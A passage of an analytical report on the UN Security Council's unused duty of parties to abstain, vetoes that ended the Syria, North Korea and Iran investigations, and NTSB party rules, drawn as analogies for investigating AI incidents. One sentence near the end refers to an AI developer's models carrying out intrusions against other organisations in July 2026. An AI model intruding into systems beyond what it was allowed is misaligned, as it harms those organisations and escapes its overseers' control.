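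Britain abstained twice more in 1947 over the Corfu Channel, where mines had damaged British warships off Albania, and eleven times on drafts and amendments about its dispute with Egypt. Egypt abstained in 1950 on the Palestine question. India and Pakistan have the best record, since each abstained on every vote about their conflict while it sat on the Council, India six times in 1950 and 1951 and Pakistan once in 1952.

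The last clear case came on 23 June 1960, when the Council voted on a resolution about the violation of Argentina's sovereignty. Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina. Argentina, then an elected member, cited Article 27(3) and did not vote, though it declined to discuss the legal analysis.

Published figures on compliance look inconsistent because they count different things.

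| What the figure counts | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Council members that stood aside, openly or implicitly accepting the rule | 6 (Argentina, Britain, Egypt, France, India, Pakistan) | 1946–1960 |
| Cases of compliance | 8 (India 4, Britain 3, Egypt 1) | 1946–1951 |
| Individual votes in which a party stood aside, not counting those on Syria and Lebanon | 22 (Britain 13, India 6, and 1 each for Argentina, Egypt and Pakistan) | 1947–1960 |
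| Cases of failure to comply | 16 | 1952–1990 |

Security Council Report cites the legal scholar Enrico Milano for the last figure. The count of eight cases and the count of 16 cover different years, so they can't be combined to show that members complied a third of the time. Compliance was incomplete in the early years too. In 1948 all four occupying powers voted on a draft about the administration of Berlin.

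No state has abstained under Article 27(3) since 1960, though some have come close. In 1978 the United States abstained "in the spirit of" the article on a resolution that criticised the US for letting the Rhodesian leader Ian Smith into the country. In 1980 Britain did not take part in a vote on Southern Rhodesia, but it did not mention the rule.

### Why members stopped obeying it

In February 1976 France vetoed a draft resolution that would have rejected its planned referendum on Mayotte, an island the Comoros claimed. Several elected members then complained that France should not have voted. France replied that for years the Council had let states vote on situations that concerned them. The president ended the argument by pointing out that a challenge must come before the vote.

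The complaint came late partly because nobody has the job of raising it. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties. The Council has never held a formal vote on either point. If it did, the accused member could insist that the preliminary question was substantive and veto that too, a manoeuvre known as the double veto. Andreas Zimmermann, who has written a commentary on the article, argues that the double veto can't be used here because it would make the duty meaningless for permanent members. His argument is persuasive but untested. An American judge who refuses to withdraw has usually at least had to answer a motion, but a Council member rarely faces one.

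A state can also avoid the duty to abstain by arguing that the matter is not a "dispute". In 1992 Libya objected when Britain, France and the United States prepared to vote on a resolution about the Lockerbie bombing, which Western investigators had blamed on Libyan agents. Britain answered that the Council was dealing with a "situation", namely Libya's failure to respond properly to the accusations. A developer in California similarly chooses whether to call an event a loss of control or a software error.

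Draft resolutions also tend to leave unclear which chapter of the Charter they fall under. Sponsors customarily cite Chapter VII when they want to use it, but they have no similar custom for Chapter VI, and leaving the chapter vague helps them win votes from states that disagree about how forceful a text should be. It also lets a party to the dispute claim that the duty to abstain does not apply.

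The other permanent members could still object, but doing so could draw attention to their own votes. In December 1989 the United States, joined by Britain and France, vetoed a draft resolution condemning the US invasion of Panama. Whichever chapter of the Charter that draft fell under, a government with such a vote on its record has little reason to start a discussion about who should abstain.

### Russia's votes on Ukraine

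During Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008, France circulated a draft calling for an end to the fighting. According to Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008), it was unlikely that anyone would invoke the duty to abstain, because it had been out of use for so long.

The draft resolution on Crimea six years later was about as clear a case for abstention as the Council is likely to get. It would have declared the Russian-backed referendum there invalid. According to Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, the text also urged the parties to seek "the peaceful resolution of this dispute" through talks and mediation, which placed it within Chapter VI. Russia vetoed it on 15 March 2014, and no Council member said that Russia should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known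 the rule well and that others did not want to challenge Russia without support. Liechtenstein, which was not on the Council, raised the point in the General Assembly twelve days later.

On 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion began, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its aggression and demanding that it withdraw. Eleven members voted for the draft and three abstained, so it would have passed if Russia had abstained. The sponsors had softened the text to win votes, replacing "condemns" with "deplores" and leaving out any reference to Chapter VII. *Remarks by Professor Jennifer Trahan* argues that the draft was therefore arguably a Chapter VI text and not open to a veto. Russia could have replied that the Charter deals with acts of aggression in Chapter VII, but it did not have to. Norway said that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter", but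 only after the vote.

Russia vetoed another draft that September, on the referendums it had organised in occupied parts of Ukraine. On 24 February 2025, it vetoed two amendments to a short US draft resolution calling for a swift end to the war. The amendments, from the Council's European members, would have added a reference to Ukraine's sovereignty and a call for a just peace in line with the Charter. The Council adopted the resolution without either, so a party to the war had in effect edited the Council's text about it.

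### The biological weapons complaint

In the autumn of 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no inspectors, but under Article VI a state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Russia was the first state to do so.

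Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October, with a draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry that would have had four weeks to report. All fifteen Council members would have sat on the commission, so Russia and the accused would both have investigated the complaint.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the draft, the United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the ten elected members abstained. Several of the ten said that Russia had not produced credible evidence, and the UN's disarmament chief had already told the Council that she knew of no such programme. According to the UN record of the meeting, Russia accused Western countries of showing that "the law does not apply to them".

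There is a good case that Russia and the United States both had a duty to abstain. The Council's power to investigate disputes is in Chapter VI, and the draft contained no coercive measures. Russia had also kept the war itself out of the text. Yet neither state abstained, and nobody on either side asked the other to. The draft had only two supporters, so it would have failed even if the United States had abstained. The United States could then have cited its abstention the next time Russia vetoed a text on Ukraine, though other states could also have cited it against the United States.

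Rejecting this complaint was probably right, but a well-founded one against a permanent member would have met the same obstacle. During the negotiations on the convention, a proposal that the permanent members give up their veto over investigations of alleged breaches failed. Article 27(3) could in theory keep an accused member from vetoing an investigation, but a permanent member found to have broken the convention could still veto sanctions under Chapter VII.

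Even if the rule were revived, a party's allies on the Council could still use their vetoes to protect it, because the duty to abstain covers only parties to a dispute. Britain and France could still have blocked this draft if the United States had abstained. Most of the 94 vetoes the United States had cast by the end of 2025 were on other states' conflicts, most often to protect Israel.

### Suppliers of arms

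One way to close that gap is to read "party" more broadly. Members have occasionally debated whether the duty should extend to states that give one side substantial diplomatic, political and military support, but have not settled the question.

In *The Judge Who Armed the War*, Bhattacharjee (2026) applies the wider reading to Sudan. In November 2024, fourteen Security Council members voted for a draft urging Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces to stop fighting each other, and only Russia voted against it. Bhattacharjee argues that Russia's material and strategic stakes in the war made it a party. Because the draft named no chapter of the Charter, Bhattacharjee looks at its language, which urges and recommends but does not order or threaten.

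That is a sensible way to tell which chapter a draft falls under. Bhattacharjee's other evidence is less convincing. Russia complained that the draft bypassed Sudan's government, and Bhattacharjee takes this as a sign that Russia itself considered it a Chapter VI text, since Chapter VII measures do not need the government's consent. But a state can object to interference under either chapter.

The wider reading of "party" would fit the purpose of the rule, since a state that arms one side has an interest in the outcome. It would also make the rule much harder to revive. Every permanent member sells or gives weapons abroad, and they would have to argue about how much support makes a state a party, as American courts have argued since *Caperton* about how much campaign spending requires a judge to recuse.

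### Is it still law?

States have broken the duty to abstain for sixty years, so it may have lapsed through what lawyers call desuetude. Security Council Report leaned toward this view in an article after the Crimea veto, concluding that obligatory abstentions "seem to have vanished under a tacit agreement".

The best argument for this view is that practice has already changed another part of the same sentence of the Charter. Read literally, "concurring votes" means that all five permanent members must vote in favour, but from the 1940s the Council treated decisions as valid even when a permanent member abstained. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted this practice because UN members had generally accepted it. If practice could change the voting requirement, it could presumably also cancel the duty to abstain.

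Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, maintains that the duty is still legally valid. Its validity depends on whether states have accepted the change in practice. They accepted the change on voluntary abstentions, but they have kept protesting when the duty to abstain is ignored. Ukraine called it "a disgrace" in 2016 that the Council ignored the rule, and Germany told the General Assembly in 2023 that Russia had violated it. Security Council Report quotes Kato as saying there is "no tacit agreement or custom" in favour of ending the duty.

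Security Council members that voted on their own disputes generally said that the matter was not a dispute or did not fall under Chapter VI. These excuses are also evidence that the duty to abstain still applied, because a state that believed otherwise would not have needed them. France came closest to challenging the rule itself, in 1976.

Kato therefore seems to have the stronger legal argument, but its practical consequences are less clear. Hans Kelsen, a leading legal theorist, wrote in 1950 that a vote cast in breach of the duty is illegal and should not count. To act on this, the Council would have to declare a resolution adopted despite a permanent member's protest, and the other four permanent members would have to support a precedent that anyone could use against them.

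The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in September 2024, calls for full adherence to the Charter's provisions, including Article 27(3). That makes it even harder to claim that states have tacitly agreed to abandon the rule. But political support for the rule is stronger outside the Council than within it. At the Council's debate on its working methods on 14 November 2025, speakers for nine states outside the Council called on members to observe the rule, including Luxembourg for the three Benelux countries and Switzerland for a group of 27. No Council member raised it, although two, Denmark and Slovenia, belonged to the Swiss group.

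Elected members have sometimes been bolder. Ecuador and Sierra Leone criticised breaches of the rule in Council meetings on Ukraine in 2023 and 2024, but neither forced a ruling on whether a particular member could vote.

### How states might revive the rule

Trahan (2023), in *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly*, urges states to make more use of the duty. The simplest way would be to state the conditions for abstention in the draft resolution. Larry Johnson, a former UN lawyer, has proposed that sponsors cite Chapter VI when the duty may apply. Kato argues that the draft could also be used to decide who the parties are. An elected member could then cite that text before the vote and ask the president for a ruling.

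This approach needs no one's permission, but a rival could misuse it by naming a permanent member as party to a dispute merely to take away its vote. The danger is modest because a draft still needs nine votes, though the accused member would certainly raise it as an objection. Kato also rejects the excuse that a member need not abstain because the Council is dealing with a "situation", since a situation can exist alongside a dispute.

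The Council could instead announce that it is resuming the practice and define the terms, as Milano suggests, but permanent members are unlikely to agree. The General Assembly, where there is no veto, could pass its own resolution, but it would not bind the Council. Security Council Report warns that states could later use a text weakened by compromise to justify ignoring the rule.

An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would carry more weight, and might settle whether the double veto applies. The Council has requested only one such opinion, in 1970, so the request would probably have to come from the Assembly. The states requesting the opinion would not control the answer, and it would still be up to the Council to apply even a favourable one. But the Court's reasoning would make it easier for an elected member to challenge a vote.

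Another idea is a public pledge, open to all 193 UN members, to abstain when the rule requires it. Similar pledges give little reason to expect this to work, because China, Russia and the United States, the permanent members that still cast vetoes, have not joined them. In 2015 France and Mexico launched a pledge under which permanent members would refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. It has the backing of 107 states, but France is the only permanent member among them. Britain and France have both joined a related code of conduct, but neither has cast a veto since 1989.

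### What the General Assembly's debates have changed

In April 2022 the Assembly adopted a less ambitious measure, a resolution led by Liechtenstein that requires it to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency special session. The state that cast the veto can speak first. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the resolution, which affected them little. Britain and France no longer use the veto, and many American vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, which the Assembly was already debating in such a session.

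By the end of 2025 the Assembly had held 13 of these debates. Nine followed Russian vetoes, two of them cast jointly with China, and four followed American ones. Every vetoing state has chosen to speak, although the resolution does not require it to explain its veto.

The explanations have not made vetoes rare. In 2024 vetoes defeated seven drafts, the most in any year since 1986. Nobody knows how many vetoes there would have been without the debates, since the wars in Gaza and Ukraine gave the permanent members more to disagree about. But the pattern resembles the Wisconsin experiment, where judges became more open but apparently no more willing to withdraw.

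Russia disputes that a veto is a failure. РАПСИ's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026) reports that Anna Evstigneeva, Russia's deputy representative, said in an Assembly debate in October 2026 that a bad resolution can make a conflict worse, citing Libya. She also said that some states propose drafts they know will fail so they can blame whoever blocks them. On this view, limiting the veto would only move the great powers' conflicts from the Council to the battlefield.

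Some of this is fair, and it resembles the case the great powers made for the veto in 1945. But it does not explain why a state should vote on its own war. The Charter gives the permanent members a veto partly to prevent clashes between them, but still requires them to abstain from Chapter VI decisions on their own disputes.

The Assembly has done more when it has gone beyond debate. After Russia's veto in February 2022, the Council referred Ukraine to an emergency special session of the Assembly, in a procedural vote that Russia could not block. The Assembly deplored the invasion within days, and that November it recommended a register of the damage, which the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, set up in 2023. The Assembly took those steps through a procedure dating from 1950, not through the veto debates. It cannot impose binding measures on states as the Council can. In an October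 2026 debate on a Chinese and Russian veto over a panel of experts on Iran, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that such debates "cannot substitute" for effective Council action, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

Later that month, a veto ended the UN peacekeeping mission that had kept monitors in Western Sahara for 35 years. As Gaston explains in *Beyond the Veto*, the mission's mandate was about to expire, and the United States drafted a one-year extension that named Morocco's autonomy plan as the "only basis" for negotiations. Russia vetoed the draft on 30 October, saying that it prejudged the outcome, and proposed renewing the existing mandate instead. The Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November, when the mission was already closing down. Article 27(3) would probably not have required Russia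 to abstain, since Russia was not a party to the territorial dispute. Gaston argues that the Assembly could preserve some of the mission's functions under its own authority, but it would have to pass a resolution to do so, and the 2022 rule requires it only to meet.

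## Investigations ended by a veto and the bodies that replaced them

Russia's veto on Western Sahara closed a mission that monitored a ceasefire. Vetoes have also ended three bodies set up to find out who had broken the rules. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts on North Korea sanctions. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of a similar panel on Iran.

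Such bodies are easy to end because the Security Council usually creates them for a fixed term, often a year. A permanent member can stop an investigation by vetoing its renewal. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran have no end date, so they stay in force after the bodies monitoring them expire.

### The joint inquiry on Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, already had a fact-finding mission in Syria by 2015. The mission could establish whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible.

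By October 2017 the inquiry had blamed Syria's government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, which killed more than 80 people that April. It had also blamed the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks.

Russia's air force had been fighting for the Syrian government since 2015, and Security Council Report counts 18 draft resolutions on Syria that Russia has vetoed since 2011. But Russia voted to create this inquiry, and voted to renew it in November 2016, after the first findings against Syria.

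Russia first vetoed a further renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the inquiry reported on Khan Shaykhun. Eleven members voted in favour, Bolivia joined Russia in voting against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. Russia said the Council should read the report before deciding, which was reasonable, since the mandate had weeks left to run. But after the report came out, Russia vetoed two more drafts in November. The last, from Japan, would have extended the inquiry by only 30 days and received twelve votes. Four members voted for a rival draft, supported by Russia, that would have renewed the inquiry but made it reopen its findings on Khan Shaykhun.

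Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the airbase where the attack was thought to have begun. This was a real weakness. The investigators had judged the town too dangerous to visit, so they depended on witnesses and on samples collected by others. But the Syrian government had itself handed over samples from the site that contained sarin, with impurities that matched sarin made by Syria's own method. By ending the inquiry, Russia prevented the investigators from filling the gaps in their evidence.

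### The vote at the OPCW

On 7 April 2018 another chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. Three days later Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have set up a new inquiry. The fact-finding mission could still go to Douma, but no international body had the job of naming the attacker.

Britain took the matter to the OPCW's members by calling a special session for June. It had an interest of its own, because it blamed Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury that March.

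OPCW members try to settle substantive matters by consensus. If they still disagree after a 24-hour delay, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Each state has one vote, none has a veto, and abstentions don't count. The British proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, when 71 would have been enough. It required OPCW staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria that the fact-finding mission had confirmed or thought likely but the joint inquiry had not reported on.

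Russia and China objected that the treaty gave the OPCW no power to assign blame. They argued that adding this power would require an amendment and that the matter belonged to the Security Council. Supporters replied that the treaty requires members to oversee its implementation and promote its purpose, and that staff who name an attacker are not punishing anyone.

The supporters have the better argument. Russia was right that a vote should not quietly rewrite a treaty, but it had accepted the two-thirds rule when it joined, and naming an attacker is a modest extension of investigating an attack. Russia's appeal to the Council's authority was also awkward, because it had just stopped the Council from using that authority.

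In November 2018, opponents voted against the budget that funded the new work, but it passed by 99 votes to 27. Members also voted 82 to 30 to reject a Russian and Chinese proposal for a group to examine the new powers.

### What the attribution team found

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team started work in 2019. In its first three reports, the team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma. In the fourth, in 2024, it blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack in 2015. The Ltamenah attacks came days before the Khan Shaykhun attack and in the same part of the country, so the team recovered at least some of what the joint inquiry might have found.

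Syria's government refused to work with the team or let it in. The investigators used witnesses outside the government's control, satellite images, expert analysis of the munitions, and material the fact-finding mission had already gathered. They did not name the attacker in Douma until January 2023, almost five years after the attack.

The Douma case was also the most disputed. Two former OPCW inspectors had challenged the fact-finding mission's conclusions, and a leaked internal assessment suggested that the gas cylinders had been placed by hand rather than dropped from a helicopter. The attribution team examined that theory and rejected it. Russia still cites the dissent, but because the team was outside the Security Council, Russia could not end its work over the dispute.

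The findings had one formal consequence. In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. They had never done this to a member before. The treaty sends the most serious cases to the Security Council, which can impose much stronger measures, such as sanctions that bind every state, but Russia still has its veto there.

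### The evidence mechanism for Syria

In December 2016, while the joint inquiry was still working, the General Assembly created a different kind of body for Syria. It was responding to Russia and China's May 2014 veto of a draft resolution that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court.

The Assembly cannot refer a country to that court. Instead, it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism. This office collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares files for any court that can hear a case. It cannot charge or try anyone, and it is useful only where a prosecutor has jurisdiction and a suspect. The OPCW's 2018 decision requires the organisation's staff to pass their own information to the mechanism.

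Russia and China voted against the mechanism. Russia argued that the Assembly had given the mechanism prosecutors' powers that the Assembly did not have, and that the UN Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a matter the Council is dealing with. Supporters pointed to the Assembly's right to create subsidiary bodies. The International Court of Justice had also accepted in 2004 that the Assembly and the Council increasingly deal with the same matter in parallel. Russia's argument would be stronger if the mechanism could bring charges, but it stores and organises evidence for courts to use, which looks well within the Assembly's powers.

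States first funded the mechanism through voluntary contributions, so it depended on governments, most of which opposed the Syrian government. Since 2020, most of its money has come from the UN's regular budget, to which Russia and China also contribute.

The mechanism could not work inside Syria while Bashar al-Assad ruled. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the mechanism's head visited Damascus that month. In 2025 the new authorities also let OPCW teams visit suspected chemical weapons sites. No workaround had achieved that access, but investigators had spent years preserving evidence, which they could compare with what they found inside Syria.

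### The panel on North Korea

The North Korea panel was older and did more routine work. From 2009, its eight experts, who included Russian and Chinese nationals, reported to the Council on how states were breaking or enforcing the sanctions.

On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew the panel, China abstained and Russia voted against. By then Russia was one of the states the panel was examining. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, writes that the panel's last annual report confirmed multiple Russian violations and noted that Russia had stopped publishing official trade data in April 2022. On weapons, the panel wrote only that it was still investigating claims that North Korea had supplied arms and munitions. In April, in the last weeks of their mandate, UN monitors concluded that debris from a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North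 Korean ballistic missile.

Russia said the sanctions were outdated and harmed civilians, and that the panel repeated biased Western information. It wanted the Council to agree to review the sanctions regularly in return for renewing the panel. There is a case for reviewing sanctions that have not stopped North Korea's weapons programme, but Russia's veto left the sanctions unchanged and ended only the panel's reporting on breaches, including Russia's own suspected breaches.

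### The monitoring team outside the UN

In October 2024, eleven states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The team's first report, in May 2025, covered the subject the UN panel had not had time to finish. The team said North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. In its second report, that October, the team estimated that North Korea had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

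North Korea had never let the UN panel in to investigate, so the new team lost little access there. The greater loss was the panel's ability to question other governments with the Council's backing. The Council had urged all states to cooperate with the panel, which could write to any government about a suspicious ship or company and publish the reply or report that none came. The new team depends mostly on what its members know and are willing to declassify. It may learn more about arms shipments this way than the panel could, but readers are less able to check its findings.

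The team also has a greater conflict of interest than the panel had. All eleven states oppose North Korea's weapons programme, and most have sent military aid to Ukraine. Their accusations may well be accurate, but a finding against Russia was harder to dismiss when it came from a panel with a Russian member. Because of the veto, an accused state's opponents took over the investigation.

Russia and North Korea call the team illegitimate because it has no UN mandate. Its members answer that the sanctions bind every UN member and that states are free to share information about violations. They are right about the law, since states do not need the Council's permission to write a report, but they cannot require anyone else to accept it or to answer their questions.

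### The panel on Iran

The dispute over Iran began with a rule designed to get around the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but a party to the deal could start a process called snapback by complaining of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. In some trade disputes, a finding has similarly taken effect unless the members agreed to reject it.

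France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in August 2025. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that on 19 September four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. Russia voted for the draft, but its ambassador, Nebenzia, insisted in *Explanation of Vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia* that this did not mean Russia accepted the snapback process. A later attempt also failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the UN Secretariat's account in the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*.

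Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions on Iran, but they could block UN monitoring of them. The Council's sanctions committee and its panel of experts formally returned with the sanctions, but the committee has to approve the panel's members by consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that China and Russia rejected the UN Secretariat's candidates in April. The committee also had no chair, because the Council could not agree on one.

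The panel therefore existed for a year without any experts. On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on an American draft to extend its mandate, which was due to expire nine days later. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reported that eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The veto mattered less than it seemed to, because the refusal to appoint anyone had already stopped the work. Rejecting candidates is also a quieter way to block a body, because it does not oblige the General Assembly to hold a debate, whereas a veto does. The American delegate said that members had also delayed or refused appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (Associated Press, 2026).

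### What the Iran panel would have examined

The panel would have reported on breaches of sanctions that freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and penalise the development of ballistic missiles. The United States says Russia and China had reason to fear such reports. According to an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, an American ambassador accused Russia of repeatedly acquiring ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026.

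The panel might have tested those claims, but it never met. The country that made them also sponsored the draft. It had attacked Iran in February 2026 and was still at war with it when the Council voted, so it had as obvious a stake as the states that vetoed the draft. Neither side's account is reliable on its own, which is a reason to have independent experts.

Russia and China justified the veto by arguing that the European states had no legal standing to trigger snapback. In their view, the resolution behind the nuclear deal therefore expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the Council's involvement. They said in a joint statement in March that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish" the committee or the panel, as quoted in The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. France replied that snapback had legally restored the resolution that created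 the panel, and that the Secretary-General had acknowledged this, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

China's delegate also gave a political reason at the General Assembly's debate on the veto, blaming the impasse on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, Global Issues reports. This is a serious complaint about American policy, but it does not explain why nobody should examine arms sales to Iran. The legal question is more relevant, and most Council members side with France. In March, eleven of them voted to keep Iran's nuclear programme on the agenda, and Russia and China could not block the vote because it was procedural. But no court has ruled on whether snapback was valid, and the opinion of two committee members was enough to stop the panel.

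The duty to abstain would not have helped, because the sanctions fall under Chapter VII of the Charter.

### No replacement for the Iran panel

Nothing appears to have replaced the Iran panel so far. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported on 1 October that the United States wanted a new multilateral body. Associated Press suggested that it might follow the North Korean model and include France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The United States and 40 other countries had met in Prague in January, but *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (Iran Watch, 2026) describes that meeting as a symposium on how to apply the sanctions, with no investigating role.

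Within the UN, the United States has said it will stop trying to set up the panel through the committee and will focus on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated. Russia and China can block both. The General Assembly could create its own monitor, as it did for Syria, but it has only debated the veto.

Britain said in that debate that the sanctions remain "binding on every Member State", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). In practice, each government now decides for itself whether a shipment breaks them, and Russia and China have already decided that no sanctions are in force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cannot judge shipments instead, because its job is to account for nuclear material. It has also been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since the strikes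 of June 2025.

A monitoring team led by the United States could probably publish a lot about Iran's arms trade. But it would have a worse conflict of interest than the North Korea team, because the United States has just fought a war against Iran. Including states that stayed out of the war and letting outsiders check the evidence would help a little.

### How the replacements compare

| Body | Access to the accused state | Legal force | Who pays | Did the accused state accept it? |
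|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inquiry on Syria | Partial | Reported to the Council, which could impose sanctions | UN budget and voluntary contributions | At first, but rejected its findings |
| OPCW attribution team | None under Assad | Members can suspend a state's rights | OPCW budget and voluntary contributions | Not under Assad |
| Syria evidence mechanism | None under Assad | None of its own; courts can use its files | Voluntary contributions, then mainly the UN budget | Not under Assad |
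| UN panel on North Korea | None | Reported to the Council | UN budget | No |
| Monitoring team on North Korea | None | None | The participating states | No |
| UN panel on Iran | Never began work | Would have reported to the Council | Would have been the UN budget | No |

Some of the workarounds compare better with the original bodies than one might expect, because none of the originals could punish anyone. Their advantage was reporting to a Council that could, but the Council was unlikely to act when a permanent member backed the accused state. In 2016 the joint inquiry blamed Syria for chlorine attacks, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution imposing sanctions over them. The loss of enforcement therefore came partly from the veto over sanctions, and renewing the inquiry would not have restored it.

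The workarounds are easier to blame for the loss of access, because a state that has lost a vote on creating an investigation has little reason to let the investigators in. Syria had at least let the joint inquiry visit Damascus and the airbase, but it refused to deal with the team that OPCW members created over its objections.

The replacements were best at establishing findings and preserving evidence. The two created by votes of a wide membership had a better claim to impartiality than the team of eleven states. All the replacements could do this work because much of the evidence was beyond the accused state's control. Witnesses fled Syria, satellites photographed ships, and missile debris landed in Ukraine. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own incidents, so a similar replacement body might recover far less.

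## Air accident investigations involving makers and states

The maker of a crashed aircraft usually knows more about it than anyone else, as an AI developer does about its model. The maker may also face lawsuits if the design was at fault. American investigators let the maker help establish the facts but keep it out of the decision on the cause. International rules are much looser for states with a stake in the crash.

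### The American party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress made the NTSB independent in 1974 because the board might need to criticise the department.

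At the start of an investigation, the NTSB's lead investigator chooses the "parties", organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and which can supply technical experts. Only the FAA has a right to take part, and only in aviation cases. A maker cannot send lawyers, or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation. Under the current regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, its representative should also, where practicable, have had no direct involvement in the accident.

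The representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* and may not withhold any relevant information. They join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, and sign the group's notes, adding any objections. Later they check the draft factual report, but the NTSB investigator decides what goes into it. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give its findings to the NTSB.

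NTSB staff then analyse the evidence without the parties. A party can submit its own view of the cause, and the NTSB's *The Party System* explains that these submissions go into the public file. The five board members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting, where the parties cannot speak to them.

The NTSB replaces the maker only in explaining what caused an accident. Courts decide legal liability, and the NTSB can only recommend safety changes, which regulators may reject. Its investigators can inspect records, issue subpoenas and decide how to test the wreckage, so they do not have to rely on the maker's goodwill. California, New York and Illinois do not assign anyone the equivalent job for AI incidents.

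### Tesla's removal in 2018

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X crashed into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. The NTSB made Tesla a party to its investigation, but Tesla broke the party rules by publishing data from the crash.

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, explained the rules to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, by phone on 6 April. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party. A few days later, Tesla issued a statement in which it blamed Huang for not watching the road. The NTSB learned of the statement on 11 April and revoked Tesla's party status that day. In a letter to Musk, the NTSB (2018) objected that Tesla had given an incomplete account and speculated about the cause.

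Tesla said that it had withdrawn from the NTSB's investigation. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reported that it did so to pre-empt its expulsion. Tesla also accused the NTSB of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety" (Fortune, 2018). Its concern about delay was reasonable, since an investigation can take more than a year and drivers may need to know about a danger sooner. But the NTSB can let a party release facts early if public safety requires it.

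The NTSB's 2020 findings partly supported Tesla, whose statement had covered only the part of the explanation that favoured it. Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, but Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane, and Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention was ineffective.

Under similar rules, Anthropic could have warned the affected organisations about its models' intrusions in July 2026, but it would have had to wait for the assessor's report before telling the public that the main cause was an operational failure.

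Expelling a party also deprives investigators of its technical help, and the NTSB kept Tesla as a party in two other investigations. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. That June a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. The NTSB responded with a more carefully designed penalty than expulsion.

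The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced that Boeing would remain a party, with the same duties, but would no longer see the information the NTSB was gathering. Boeing also lost the right to question other participants at a hearing, and the NTSB said it would subpoena the company to appear. A year later the NTSB concluded that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

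### How the parties can still shape the evidence

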